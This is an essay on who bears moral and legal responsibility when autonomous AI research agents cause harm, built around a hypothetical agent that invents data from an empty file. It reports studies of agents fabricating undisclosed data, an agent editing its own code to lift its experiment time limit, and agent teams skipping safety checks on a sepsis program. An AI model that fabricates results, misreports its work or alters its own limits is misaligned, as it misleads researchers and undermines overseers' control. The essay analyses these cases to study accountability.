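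Sparrow's position may seem inconsistent, since his machine is autonomous enough to excuse the officer but not autonomous enough to take the blame. He replies with the example of child soldiers, who make their own decisions, so their commanders do not fully control them, but who cannot fully grasp the moral significance of what they do. The example supports him only in part, because an adult who sends children into battle may not control whom they shoot but is surely to blame for sending them.

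Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because combatants owe it to the people they kill to ensure that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. This duty belongs to war and does not obviously extend to false research findings. The rest of his argument applies to research agents only if their autonomy amounts to more than unpredictability. If an agent's output merely varies in ways nobody can forecast, its users accept that risk and are responsible for the results, as they would be with artillery. Sparrow admits that he cannot say precisely what the stronger kind of autonomy would be.

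Sparrow also discusses a case closer to the supervising scientist's. A fighter pilot decides whether to shoot by looking at a display on which an AI has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still blame the pilot if the display is wrong. A scientist who approves an agent's manuscript relies on the agent in much the same way. However, the pilot may have only seconds to decide and cannot stop to check the raw data.

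### The wish to punish

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher describes a "retribution gap", where people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. He argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that robots will cause more harm as they spread. People will therefore want to blame the robots or their makers, but often neither will deserve it.

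For the psychological part, Danaher cites evidence that people readily see events as someone's doing, punish those who break a group's rules even when doing so leaves them worse off, and fit the punishment to how blameworthy the offender is. For the moral part, he holds that a person deserves retribution only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it or were grossly negligent. He thinks the makers of learning machines will often meet none of these conditions, because the machines do things their makers neither intend nor expect. He also thinks it would be unfair to call someone reckless just for building an autonomous machine that might do harm.

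A strict believer in retribution could say that there is no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. Danaher accepts this, but he worries about what people will do when their wish for retribution goes unsatisfied. They may find a scapegoat, or lose faith in a legal system that punishes nobody. He also sees an opening for those who would like to abandon retribution altogether. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* grants Danaher's other steps for the sake of argument, but questions the link between people's wish for retribution and the view that retribution is right.

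Compensation is an easier problem, because victims can be paid through insurance or strict liability without anyone being proved at fault. Danaher also considers making senior managers answer for their companies' robots, as commanders answer for their troops. This might close the retribution gap, but he warns that it could punish people who do not deserve it. His example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general executed for crimes his troops committed in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

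Suppose another researcher spends a year building on the false finding from the empty file. On learning that the finding is false, that researcher will probably want someone to suffer for it, and the obvious target is the scientist whose name is on the paper. If the scientist was merely careless, they may deserve criticism but not, by Danaher's standard, retribution. A retribution gap can therefore exist even when someone is culpable to a lesser degree.

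### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of four gaps, which have different causes. The examples in the right-hand column apply this account to the empty-file story.

| Gap | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability: nobody deserves blame for a wrong outcome | Many people are involved, and the system is hard to predict and control, so each has a fair excuse | Each party says it could not have known what the agent would do |
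| Moral accountability: people cannot explain their actions to one another | Opaque models, trade secrets and long chains of decisions | The scientist cannot say where the measurements came from |
| Public accountability: public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens | Officials' discretion passes to programmers and private contractors, whose work is harder to scrutinise | A health agency relies on the paper and cannot explain its evidence |
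| Active responsibility: people do too little to prevent harm | They do not recognise their duties, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them | The builder tells the agent never to stop and adds no check for empty files |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example of a moral accountability gap is a doctor who cannot tell a patient why an AI system reached its diagnosis. Their example of a public accountability gap is private contractors who could not or would not explain errors in the systems some US states used to allocate welfare benefits. They illustrate the active responsibility gap with a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that its products benefit the public and that limiting their harm to privacy is someone else's job.

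Closing one responsibility gap can leave another open. If the agent keeps a full record of its work, the scientist can find out within minutes that the measurements came from a script. This restores much of the scientist's ability to explain the paper, but it does not settle whether anyone deserves blame. The record also may not show why the model invented data instead of stopping, and even the model's developer may be unable to explain that.

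Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's position "fatalism" because it treats the gap as new and intractable. They point out that large organisations created culpability gaps long before machines could learn. They also argue that someone who puts a system to use knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour can be culpable for the result, as a commander might be for deploying a weapon or a manager for putting a car on the road. They consider this more controversial for developers, who have less say in such decisions.

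### Foreseeing an output and foreseeing a kind of output

Matthias claims that nobody could have predicted a particular output and concludes that nobody is to blame for it. This inference, the weakest step in his argument, holds only if nobody could have foreseen that kind of output either.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, illustrates the difference with dice. The maker of a fair six-sided die chooses the probabilities without choosing any particular roll. Suppose that some damage occurs whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The chance that five rolls all match is 6 × (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 1,296. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is roughly the chance of rolling one particular number five times.) If an event has probability *p* on each attempt, and there are *n* independent attempts, the probability that it happens at least once is

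1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If customers make 10,000 separate attempts at five rolls, the probability of at least one match is over 99.9%. The maker cannot predict which customer will suffer the damage, but can be almost certain that at least one will. Hilbert concludes that randomness shifts culpability from the particular output to the decision to make something with those odds, rather than removing it. The degree of culpability depends on what the maker knew or should have known about the unlikely outcomes.

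The likelihood of encountering fabrication differs for the scientist and the developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a research agent invents data without disclosing it in 1 run out of 10,000. A scientist who runs ten studies has about a 0.1% chance of receiving one such result. A developer whose model performs 100,000 runs should expect about ten, even though runs of the same model are not fully independent. The developer is therefore well placed to foresee that fabrication will happen somewhere, although it knows nothing about this laboratory. The scientist has less reason to expect fabrication but can easily discover it by opening the file.

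Matthias partly anticipates this objection in his footnotes. He grants that makers can predict learning machines statistically, but replies that this does not settle the question of responsibility because it does not rule out errors. But responsibility does not require that much certainty. A driver who habitually runs red lights cannot predict at which crossing there will be a pedestrian, but is still to blame for hitting one. Matthias also concedes that an elevator company might be responsible for selling its elevators without proper warnings. He sets this aside as "a different point", though it may be the main one for research agents.

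Even Matthias's examples involve foreseeable kinds of harm. He imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. The manufacturer might not have predicted the galloping, but anyone can foresee that a machine running around an apartment might hit a child. The designers of the lung cancer system accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, so they foresaw the false alarms. If they are blameless, it is because the risk was worth taking. Under the five conditions of culpability, they are excused because they did nothing wrong, not because they were ignorant.

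If the kind of harm is described too broadly, every harm becomes foreseeable. Everyone knows that software can go wrong, but knowing this doesn't help a scientist decide what to check. A more useful standard requires the description to suggest a particular precaution. "Agents sometimes invent measurements when a data file is empty" meets this standard because the builder can respond by testing for empty files and the scientist by opening the file.

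The distinction does not fully answer Matthias's argument. Hilbert is writing about legal liability in the United States, and moral culpability may require more. The stricter view of Mary's broken arm requires foresight of the particular kind of injury. On that view, a developer who knew only that its model sometimes fills gaps might be to blame for releasing it without precautions, but not for this false finding.

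### What people could foresee then and now

Legal writers still use Matthias's premise. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) cites it in discussing liability for harm: if a system's learned behaviour goes beyond what its design made foreseeable, it is difficult to hold the manufacturer responsible, and the user is excused for lack of control. The claim about manufacturers has become much harder to defend for research agents that fabricate.

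The first builders of autonomous research agents could reasonably say they were surprised. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the builders of The AI Scientist recall that they began with "very few presuppositions about what an autonomous science agent could achieve". They had set a time limit on each experiment, and the agent edited the code to change its own limit. A builder in 2024 might not have thought to guard against that, but one who reads their account now cannot use that excuse.

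Evidence about invented data has become public in a similar way. In September 2025 Luo and colleagues released the first version of their study, including the cases of undisclosed synthetic data. They advised developers to test their systems for the flaws the study examined and to release logs and code with every paper. Shah, one of the researchers, presented the results at a research integrity conference in Vancouver in May 2026, and general news outlets such as NDTV covered them. Library Learning Space passed on the warning that such problems might affect AI-assisted studies without their authors' knowledge. The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts* describes a separate analysis of about 1,000 reports from AI research systems, in which invented content accounted for nearly 20% of the errors. One system claimed that an investment fund had earned exactly 30.2% a year for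 20 years, a figure that was not publicly available.

The 2025 results weaken the excuse of ignorance more for some people than for others. A company that builds research agents should follow studies of them, so it lost much of that excuse when the results were published. An institution choosing such a product in the summer of 2026 could have found the warnings with a brief search. A biologist who used an agent in late 2025 might reasonably have missed a machine learning preprint, although that excuse becomes weaker with every news report. It is also weaker if the biologist's institution provided training, but stronger if the institution recommended the product without mentioning the risk.

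A developer that tests a model for fabrication before release may also be creating evidence of which hazards it knew about. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts use manufacturers' internal risk assessments to establish which hazards were known or knowable, and cites a case in which oil companies' documents showed that they had foreseen contamination. Skipping the tests would not be a safe legal strategy, because "knowable" also covers what a reasonable test would have found.

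Lawyers who filed documents with AI-invented content have argued in their defence that the system is a black box. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) rejects this defence because, if fabrication follows in a calculable way from a model's design and its input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk. Repeated observation is enough to make a kind of failure foreseeable, even without a full theory of the mechanism. People knew that unsafe bridges collapsed before they could calculate why.

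Published evidence can also change how serious the fault is. Danaher doubted that makers would be reckless, because they would not expect their machines to misbehave. But a builder who has read that agents invent data, and still ships one with orders never to stop and no check on its inputs, is indifferent to a known risk. That is recklessness, which meets even Danaher's standard for retribution. A builder who adds the check and warns users has a much better defence if invented data still gets through.

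Matthias's argument remains strongest when an agent fails in a way nobody has seen before. Each new model may fail in such ways, and warnings about earlier models may not describe these failures well enough to suggest a precaution. A builder who had carefully guarded against empty files would have had little reason to expect the error in Lee and colleagues' tests, where an agent checked its experiments against its own incomplete list.

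## How responsibility is lost among many contributors

Matthias traced the responsibility gap to machines that nobody can predict. Responsibility can also disappear when every machine does what its makers expect, because many people contributed to the outcome. Thompson (1980) described this problem of many hands in government, where so many officials shape each decision that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible.

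The two usual responses are to blame whoever is at the top and to blame everyone together. Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped cause the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, considers the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. In a large organisation this is often true, because staff are easy to replace. But if it excuses one official, it also excuses the replacement, and so on until nobody is responsible. Ignorance is often a poor excuse too, because officials are still responsible if they should have foreseen the kind of mistake that occurred. An oil executive, for example, should know that drilling teams are likely to skip procedures when they have strong incentives to finish quickly.

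Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused "the environmental harm from the Gulf oil spill", but it is easier to name those who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no one is obviously to blame for a false finding entering the literature, but only a few people could be to blame for not checking whether the file had any rows. He concedes that several small faults can still add up to a disaster far worse than anything any one person deserves blame for.

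### The problem without a learning machine

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing and described four barriers to accountability, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) summarise. The examples below come from the empty-file story.

- **Many hands:** several people contribute, so it is hard to attribute blame. The developer, the builder, the institution and the scientist all had a part in the false finding.
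- **Bugs:** developers shrug off errors as unavoidable. The builder says that every language model makes things up occasionally.
- **The computer as scapegoat:** people blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. The scientist says that the AI did it.
- **Ownership without liability:** companies own software without having to answer for what it does. The developer keeps the rights to its model, and its terms of use disclaim all errors.

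These barriers can arise without a machine that learns. One of Nissenbaum's cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine with conventional software that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. A teaching example in TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* involves no computer. One person studies the atomic properties of a new fire-resistant material, a second designs firefighters' outfits from it, a third runs the fire brigade that hired the designer, and a fourth cleans the outfits. The material turns out to be carcinogenic in certain conditions. All four were doing ordinary jobs, and it is not obvious that any of them did wrong.

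In a book reviewed by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem of many hands more strictly, as a case where a collective can reasonably be held morally responsible for an outcome but no individual can. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* instead describes the problem, when something has gone wrong, as not knowing who is responsible.

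Suppose one engineer at the system builder saw the agent invent data during testing and told nobody. That engineer is culpable, even if a hundred colleagues worked on the product and no outsider ever learns who it was. An investigator who could read the company's messages might identify the engineer. But if everyone involved made small, reasonable decisions that combined badly, there is no culprit to find.

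The stricter definition also requires a collective that can be responsible. Van de Poel and his co-authors include organised groups, people who act jointly, and "occasional collections", whose members share no aim but could reasonably be expected to organise to prevent harm. The builder's staff are an organised group (whether a company can itself deserve blame is a separate dispute). The four parties together are at most an occasional collection, because the developer has never heard of the laboratory. If nobody could reasonably expect them to coordinate, there is no problem of many hands between them under this definition.

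### What a learning machine adds

A learning machine makes the problem worse in two ways. First, it gives people a second excuse. Like an employee of the oil company, the people around a research agent can say that others made the important decisions, but they can also say that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. Second, the contributor closest to the false finding is now the agent rather than a person, and if it is not a moral agent, no one bears its share of the blame.

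The number of contributors also grows. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that an agent may act on the builder's standing instructions, the user's prompt, text its own model generated, and input from tools and other agents. Many agents working together can create their own many-hands problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) contrasts this with human organisations, where a chain of command determines who answers for a decision. In a team of AI agents, the coordinating agent is nominally in charge but sees little of the other agents' reasoning, while those agents control the details without knowing the wider context. Anyone tracing the source of a false number has to examine both the team of agents and the organisations that built and used it.

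### A group decision that its members reject

The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that a group can be responsible for something when none of its members is, even if everyone knows who did what. His argument uses a quirk of voting. Suppose three researchers must decide whether to publish a paper written by an agent. They agree to vote separately on the data and the analysis, and to publish if a majority accepts each.

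| Member | Are the data sound? | Is the analysis sound? | Should we publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The rule requires them to publish, although two of the three think they shouldn't. Ben can say he voted against the analysis, and Chloe can say she voted against the data. Anna supported publication, so she might still be to blame.

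Pettit's own example avoids this by adding a third question. A committee of three workers must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. They vote on whether the danger is serious, whether the device works and whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each member answers "no" to a different question, so all three oppose the pay cut, but every question passes two to one and the cut goes ahead. If the workers' spouses complain, each member can truthfully reply that they opposed it. Pettit concludes that the spouses can blame only the group. He also worries that people could exploit such gaps by designing procedures that serve their interests and leave none of them answerable.

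Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, object that each worker could have voted "no" on all three questions to block a pay cut they thought unjustified. If such strategic voting is acceptable, all three are responsible because they could have done it, but if it is wrong to misstate one's beliefs, Pettit is right that none of them is. Braham and van Hees are more hesitant to demand strategic voting when the questions are factual and the voters were chosen as experts. People judging a research paper fit that description rather well, so Pettit's argument is harder to dismiss in science than in politics.

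But real researchers have options that the table omits. Ben and Chloe could have refused to put their names on the paper, or objected to the voting rule before anyone used it. If the file was empty, Anna and Ben were wrong about the data and could have found out by opening it, so they may be culpable for their careless votes. Pettit's gap arises only if everyone judged each question with reasonable care.

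### Why complete gaps may be rare

Braham and van Hees call responsibility gaps in group decisions "voids", and they think philosophers have been too quick to find them. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if they chose freely, their conduct was one of its causes, and they had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. These conditions are easier to meet than they may seem.

A person's action is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Suppose three hikers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two could have managed it. All three are causes of the rescue, because each belongs to a pair that was strong enough but would have failed without that hiker. A simpler test, which counts an action as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it, would find that none of them caused the rescue. *Using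 Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty in measuring how agents restrict one another's movements. A group can sometimes restrict someone's options even though no member does so alone, so the paper proposes scoring groups as well as individuals.

A person who could not have prevented an outcome still had an opportunity to do otherwise if they could have avoided contributing to it. Braham and van Hees imagine two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. The first could not have saved the victim, because the second was determined to shoot anyway, but could have avoided being one of the killers. The alternative must also be reasonable, so a driver who hands over a car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery the thief then uses it to commit.

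Their account can hold every contributor responsible in cases where others would hold no one responsible. If herders ruin a shared pasture by grazing too many animals, every herder whose animals contributed is responsible, provided they could reasonably have kept fewer. By the same reasoning, a co-author who suspects that the data are invented is not excused because the others would have published anyway, since the co-author could at least have withdrawn.

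However, Braham and van Hees assume that people know which outcomes will follow from which combinations of actions, and are uncertain only about what the others will do. Their argument shows that having a large number of contributors is rarely enough to excuse everyone, but it does not rebut the claim that nobody knew the agent would invent data.

In 2018, they found that a procedure that never leaves a void must either be a dictatorship or allow "fragmentation", in which different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) summarises this result, which concerns votes like the one in the table. Suppose Anna answers only for the data and Ben only for the analysis. Both parts of the paper then have an owner, but neither owner has to check that Ben analysed the data Anna approved,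 which was the check that mattered in the empty-file story. A laboratory can avoid both voids and fragmentation by letting one person decide, but that has problems of its own.

### Gaps in the procedure itself

Recent formal work uses a stricter test, under which a person is responsible for an outcome only if they could at some point have guaranteed a different one, no matter what anyone else did. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when everyone can see the earlier moves, a yes-or-no procedure leaves no responsibility gap only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which one person can at some point settle the matter either way, however the process unfolds.

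In one of their examples, a dean can make a decision or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have, so on this test the dean is responsible whatever the committee decides. Naumov and Tao add that, to be responsible, people must also know how to get the better outcome. Someone who draws the wrong straw could have drawn the other one, but had no way of knowing which to pick.

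In Jiang and Naumov's example of a gap, a prisoner on death row asks for clemency, which in many US states requires the agreement of both a board and the governor. Suppose both refuse, and DNA evidence later shows that the prisoner was innocent. Neither could have guaranteed clemency, so neither is responsible on the strict test, even if they decide in turn. On Braham and van Hees's account, both would be responsible, because each could have supported the request and so avoided contributing to the execution. This verdict seems better, and if it is, some of the gaps identified by the strict test are not real.

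Under the strict test, though, there is no gap in the case of the empty file. Suppose the builder could have written code to check for empty files, the institution could have inspected the raw data, and the scientist could have looked at the file, and any one of these checks would have stopped publication. Each party could have guaranteed that the paper did not appear, so all three are responsible, which is known in this literature as "diffusion of responsibility".

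In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) treat having several responsible parties as a defect, because people may leave the work to one another and then blame one another. They consider a bill that fails in the United States because the president vetoes it and Congress does not override the veto. Either could have saved the bill, so each can blame the other. They prove that when people act in turn and know what has happened so far, only elected dictatorships avoid this diffusion of responsibility.

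Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a safeguard. Their "peer *k*-oversight" requires that at least *k* agents be responsible for every harmful outcome. With two-oversight, one faulty or rogue agent cannot cause harm unless another agent also fails to prevent it. They prove that if any division of control among agents achieves *k*-oversight, then some division among just *k* agents does too, and they give an efficient method for finding it.

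By this definition, the empty-file story has three-oversight, yet the false finding still appeared. The mathematics identifies who could have prevented the harm, but not whether they would make the effort. If adding overseers makes each one less careful, the extra protection may be much smaller than it looks.

### How much each skipped check counts

So far, people have been either responsible or not. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a measure with degrees. If a person's action was a cause of an outcome, their degree of responsibility is

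1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action alone decided the outcome. Someone whose action was not a cause scores 0.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election among 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five other voters would have to switch sides before a given voter's vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

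When all three parties skip their checks on the empty file, the score depends on how many checks it would have taken to stop the paper.

| Checks needed to stop publication | Other changes needed (*k*) | Each party's degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | 2 | 1/3 |

In the story, any one check would have been enough, so each party scores 1. The scores can add up to 3 because each measures how close a party came to being decisive, not its share of a fixed amount of responsibility, so having two equally careless colleagues does not reduce anyone's score.

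Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure broadly matches how people assign responsibility. But it can overlook differences in power, as *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) points out. Suppose that publication stops only if the scientist and at least one of the other two parties, the builder and the institution, object. All three score 1/2, even though publication can't be stopped without the scientist, while the builder and the institution can replace each other. The 2021 paper instead uses the Shapley value, which averages the difference each party makes over all the orders in which they could object. This gives the scientist 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each.

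Neither score takes into account what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given what they believed before they acted. It averages their degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighting each by the probability they gave it. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

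Now suppose that the builder, the institution and the scientist were each 90% sure that someone else would check the data. If someone else had checked, skipping one's own check would have done no harm. If nobody else did, it would have been decisive. Each party's degree of blame is therefore

(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.1.

By the first measure, all three are fully responsible for the false finding, but by the second they are hardly to blame. Each person's blame shrinks as the number of others they can rely on grows. If each of the others has an independent 50% chance of checking, the blame is 0.25 with two others, about 0.03 with five and about 0.001 with ten.

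The measure can make people look too innocent. The figure of 0.1 assumes that each party was sure the paper would be false unless someone checked it. If they thought that agents invent data in only 1 run out of 10,000, each party's blame falls to 0.00001. Similarly, a drunk driver who kills someone on a trip with a 1 in 1,000 risk of a death would have a degree of blame of only 0.001. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, both of which matter morally. Their "blame" is closer to how much a person expected to contribute to the harm than to how much criticism they deserve.

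### Relying on someone else's check

The low figure also assumes that the parties were justified in being 90% sure, and perhaps they were not. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies from it. The degree of blame is 0 when judged by what the doctor believed, but high if the danger was well documented and the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure.

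To be 90% sure that at least one of two other parties will check, a person must give each about a 68% chance of doing so, assuming their decisions are independent. That estimate is optimistic without an agreement or some experience of how the others work. If 20% is a more reasonable estimate for each, there is a 64% chance that neither will check, and the degree of blame rises from 0.1 to 0.64.

Confidence of this kind also tends to undermine itself. If one party skips a check because others will probably do it, the others can skip it for the same reason. They are therefore likely to be less reliable when it is more tempting to rely on them.

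Some parties have better reason than others to rely on someone else to check. The builder finishes its work long before the file exists and may have told customers to verify their data, so it has some reason to expect the scientist to check. That reason is weak if the agent's polished reports discourage people from looking further. The institution can reasonably rely on its scientists if it has told them that checking is their job and trained them to do it.

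The scientist has the weakest justification for guessing what the others did. By the time of publication, the scientist can ask the institution whether anyone has inspected the data, or can open the file, which is even quicker. If the institution had promised to inspect every dataset, the scientist could reasonably rely on that promise, and the institution would be culpable for breaking it.

### Teams of agents that check less

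AI agents also seem to leave checks to one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided a programming job into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. The study tested five Claude models, usually with around 30 runs for each model and type of team.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up to save money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching the 27 needed to meet the 95% target at $4,000 each, while discharging everyone else at $500, costs an average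 of $1,445.

Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

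To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another Claude model read the records of each run. In the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Agents tended to stay within their assigned part of the job. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 percentage points. It shrank to 4 points, and was no longer statistically significant, after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

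This is good evidence that missing checks explain much of the sepsis result, but it is not conclusive. The researchers observed these three behaviours rather than assigning them at random, and the model that labelled them had been given each run's outcome. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap either. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable solution was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. A similar combination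 worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

The study tested only Claude models and included no research tasks, so it does not show that teams fabricate more than single agents. But a team might still mishandle the empty file. One agent must produce an analysis from the file, and another must describe the resulting numbers. Unless some agent is responsible for tracing the numbers back to real measurements, each can complete its own part and leave the problem to the others.

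If the agents are not moral agents, none of them is culpable for this. The system builder decides whether to divide the work, what each agent may see, and whether any of them is in charge of the whole. Before this study, a builder could reasonably have assumed that nine agents would catch more mistakes than one, but a builder who now assumes this without testing it has a much weaker excuse.

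## The reply that some person is nearly always at fault

The people involved with a research agent can say that nobody could have predicted what it did, or that others made the important decisions. Many philosophers doubt that these excuses can work for everyone at once. They think some person is nearly always responsible when a machine causes harm, but they disagree about who and why.

They dispute different parts of Matthias's argument. He held that blame requires control, and that control requires knowing how the machine will behave (premise 1). The makers of a learning machine lack that control (premise 2), its operators lack it too (premise 3), and nobody else has more control than they do (premise 4).

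| Reply | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| The machine works under human supervision | Premise 3, and premise 2 where the makers keep updating the machine |
| People control the risk, if not the particular result | The part of premise 1 that ties control to knowing how the machine will behave |
| Blame traces back to an earlier choice | The assumption in premise 1 that a person needs control at the time of the harm |
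| Our practices of holding people responsible can adapt | The assumption that premise 1 states fixed conditions |
| Many people must answer for the harm, whether or not they were at fault | Premise 1, if "responsible" means having to answer for something rather than deserving blame |

### Working under supervision

*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) begins with two car crashes from 2016. A Google self-driving car hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. Later, a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car, and Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". The companies assigned responsibility differently, but both promised to update their cars. Nyholm holds that machines like these act under human authority, and that the difficulty is working out which people have that authority.

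He compares an automated car to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked. The child does most of the work, but the parent chose the task, watches, and steps in if the raking goes badly. If an adult gets a child to rob a bank in the same way, we hold the adult responsible for the robbery. The car also pursues a goal someone else set, follows rules, and defers to people who can stop or change it. It cannot defend its conduct or respond to criticism, so it can't be responsible itself.

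This describes a research agent fairly well. The scientist sets the question, can end the run and decides whether to publish. People have to answer for how they use their tools, so the scientist's responsibility is much the same even if software can't really collaborate with anyone.

Nyholm suggests identifying the most responsible human by asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. For a research agent, no one person is the answer to all four questions. The scientist can stop it, but the builder wrote its instructions about when to give up and knows more about how it works. The builder may also see thousands of runs while the scientist sees ten. Nyholm does not settle who is most responsible in such cases.

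The reply also depends on real supervision. Nyholm accepts that a gap could open if people lost control of a machine altogether. A scientist who approves a hundred agent-written papers a week hasn't lost control in that sense, but is supervising in name only. If we blame that scientist for failing to supervise, the blame is more for an earlier choice than for anything that happened during the run.

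### Controlling a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, concedes more to Matthias and Sparrow. Like Sparrow, he imagines a drone that bombs surrendering soldiers, but this drone has mistaken them for a legitimate target. His definition of control is deliberately strict. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
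- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

The commander doesn't control whether the drone bombs these soldiers, because in similar situations it might have attacked someone else or nobody. But the commander does control whether the drone flies, and therefore whether a bombing might happen. Let *A* be the set of possible situations in which the drone flies and bombs these soldiers, and *B* the set in which it flies, whether or not it bombs anyone. *A* is a subset of *B*, and the commander controls *B* but not *A*.

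Himmelreich thinks control over *B* is enough to meet the control condition. Suppose a killer starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer cannot control which victim dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. To show that bad intentions aren't essential, he adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who knowingly sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save a climber. The climber and one ranger die. The commander must answer for taking the risk, but deserves blame only if taking it was, for example, negligent or reckless.

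But *B* includes every flight on which nothing goes wrong. Anyone who switches on a machine controls an outcome like *B*, so this control cannot show that they did anything blameworthy. Himmelreich accepts that blame also depends on other facts, such as the evidence the commander had and the duties of the role. He leaves open how improbable a harm can be and still count as part of the risk someone took.

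The supervising scientist has a weaker excuse than the commander, because the finished paper exists before the scientist has to decide anything. The false finding comes out if the scientist submits the paper and the reviewers let it through, and not otherwise. The scientist therefore comes close to controlling the particular outcome, even by Himmelreich's strict test. The scientist didn't know the finding was false, and any excuse has to rest on that ignorance.

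### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Ignorance is a poor excuse when it is the person's own fault. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame the driver for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Ignorance can also result from an earlier choice, as when a doctor stops reading medical journals and later prescribes a treatment that the journals warn against. Holly Smith, who wrote about culpable ignorance in 1983, called the earlier choice a "benighting act" because it leaves the person in the dark.

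With research agents, the earlier choice might be the developer's decision to release a model without testing how it handles missing data, the institution's decision to buy a product without asking about this, or the scientist's decision not to read the logs. It might also be the still earlier decision to delegate the task to a machine at all.

Tracing has two limits. First, it works only if the earlier choice was itself culpable. Suppose a scientist misses a training session about invented data because their child is in hospital. Their ignorance results from a choice they can't be blamed for. Delegating work to an agent isn't wrong either, if the agent is reasonably reliable and someone intends to check its work. Every harm done by a machine follows a decision to use it, so pointing to that decision is not enough to identify a fault.

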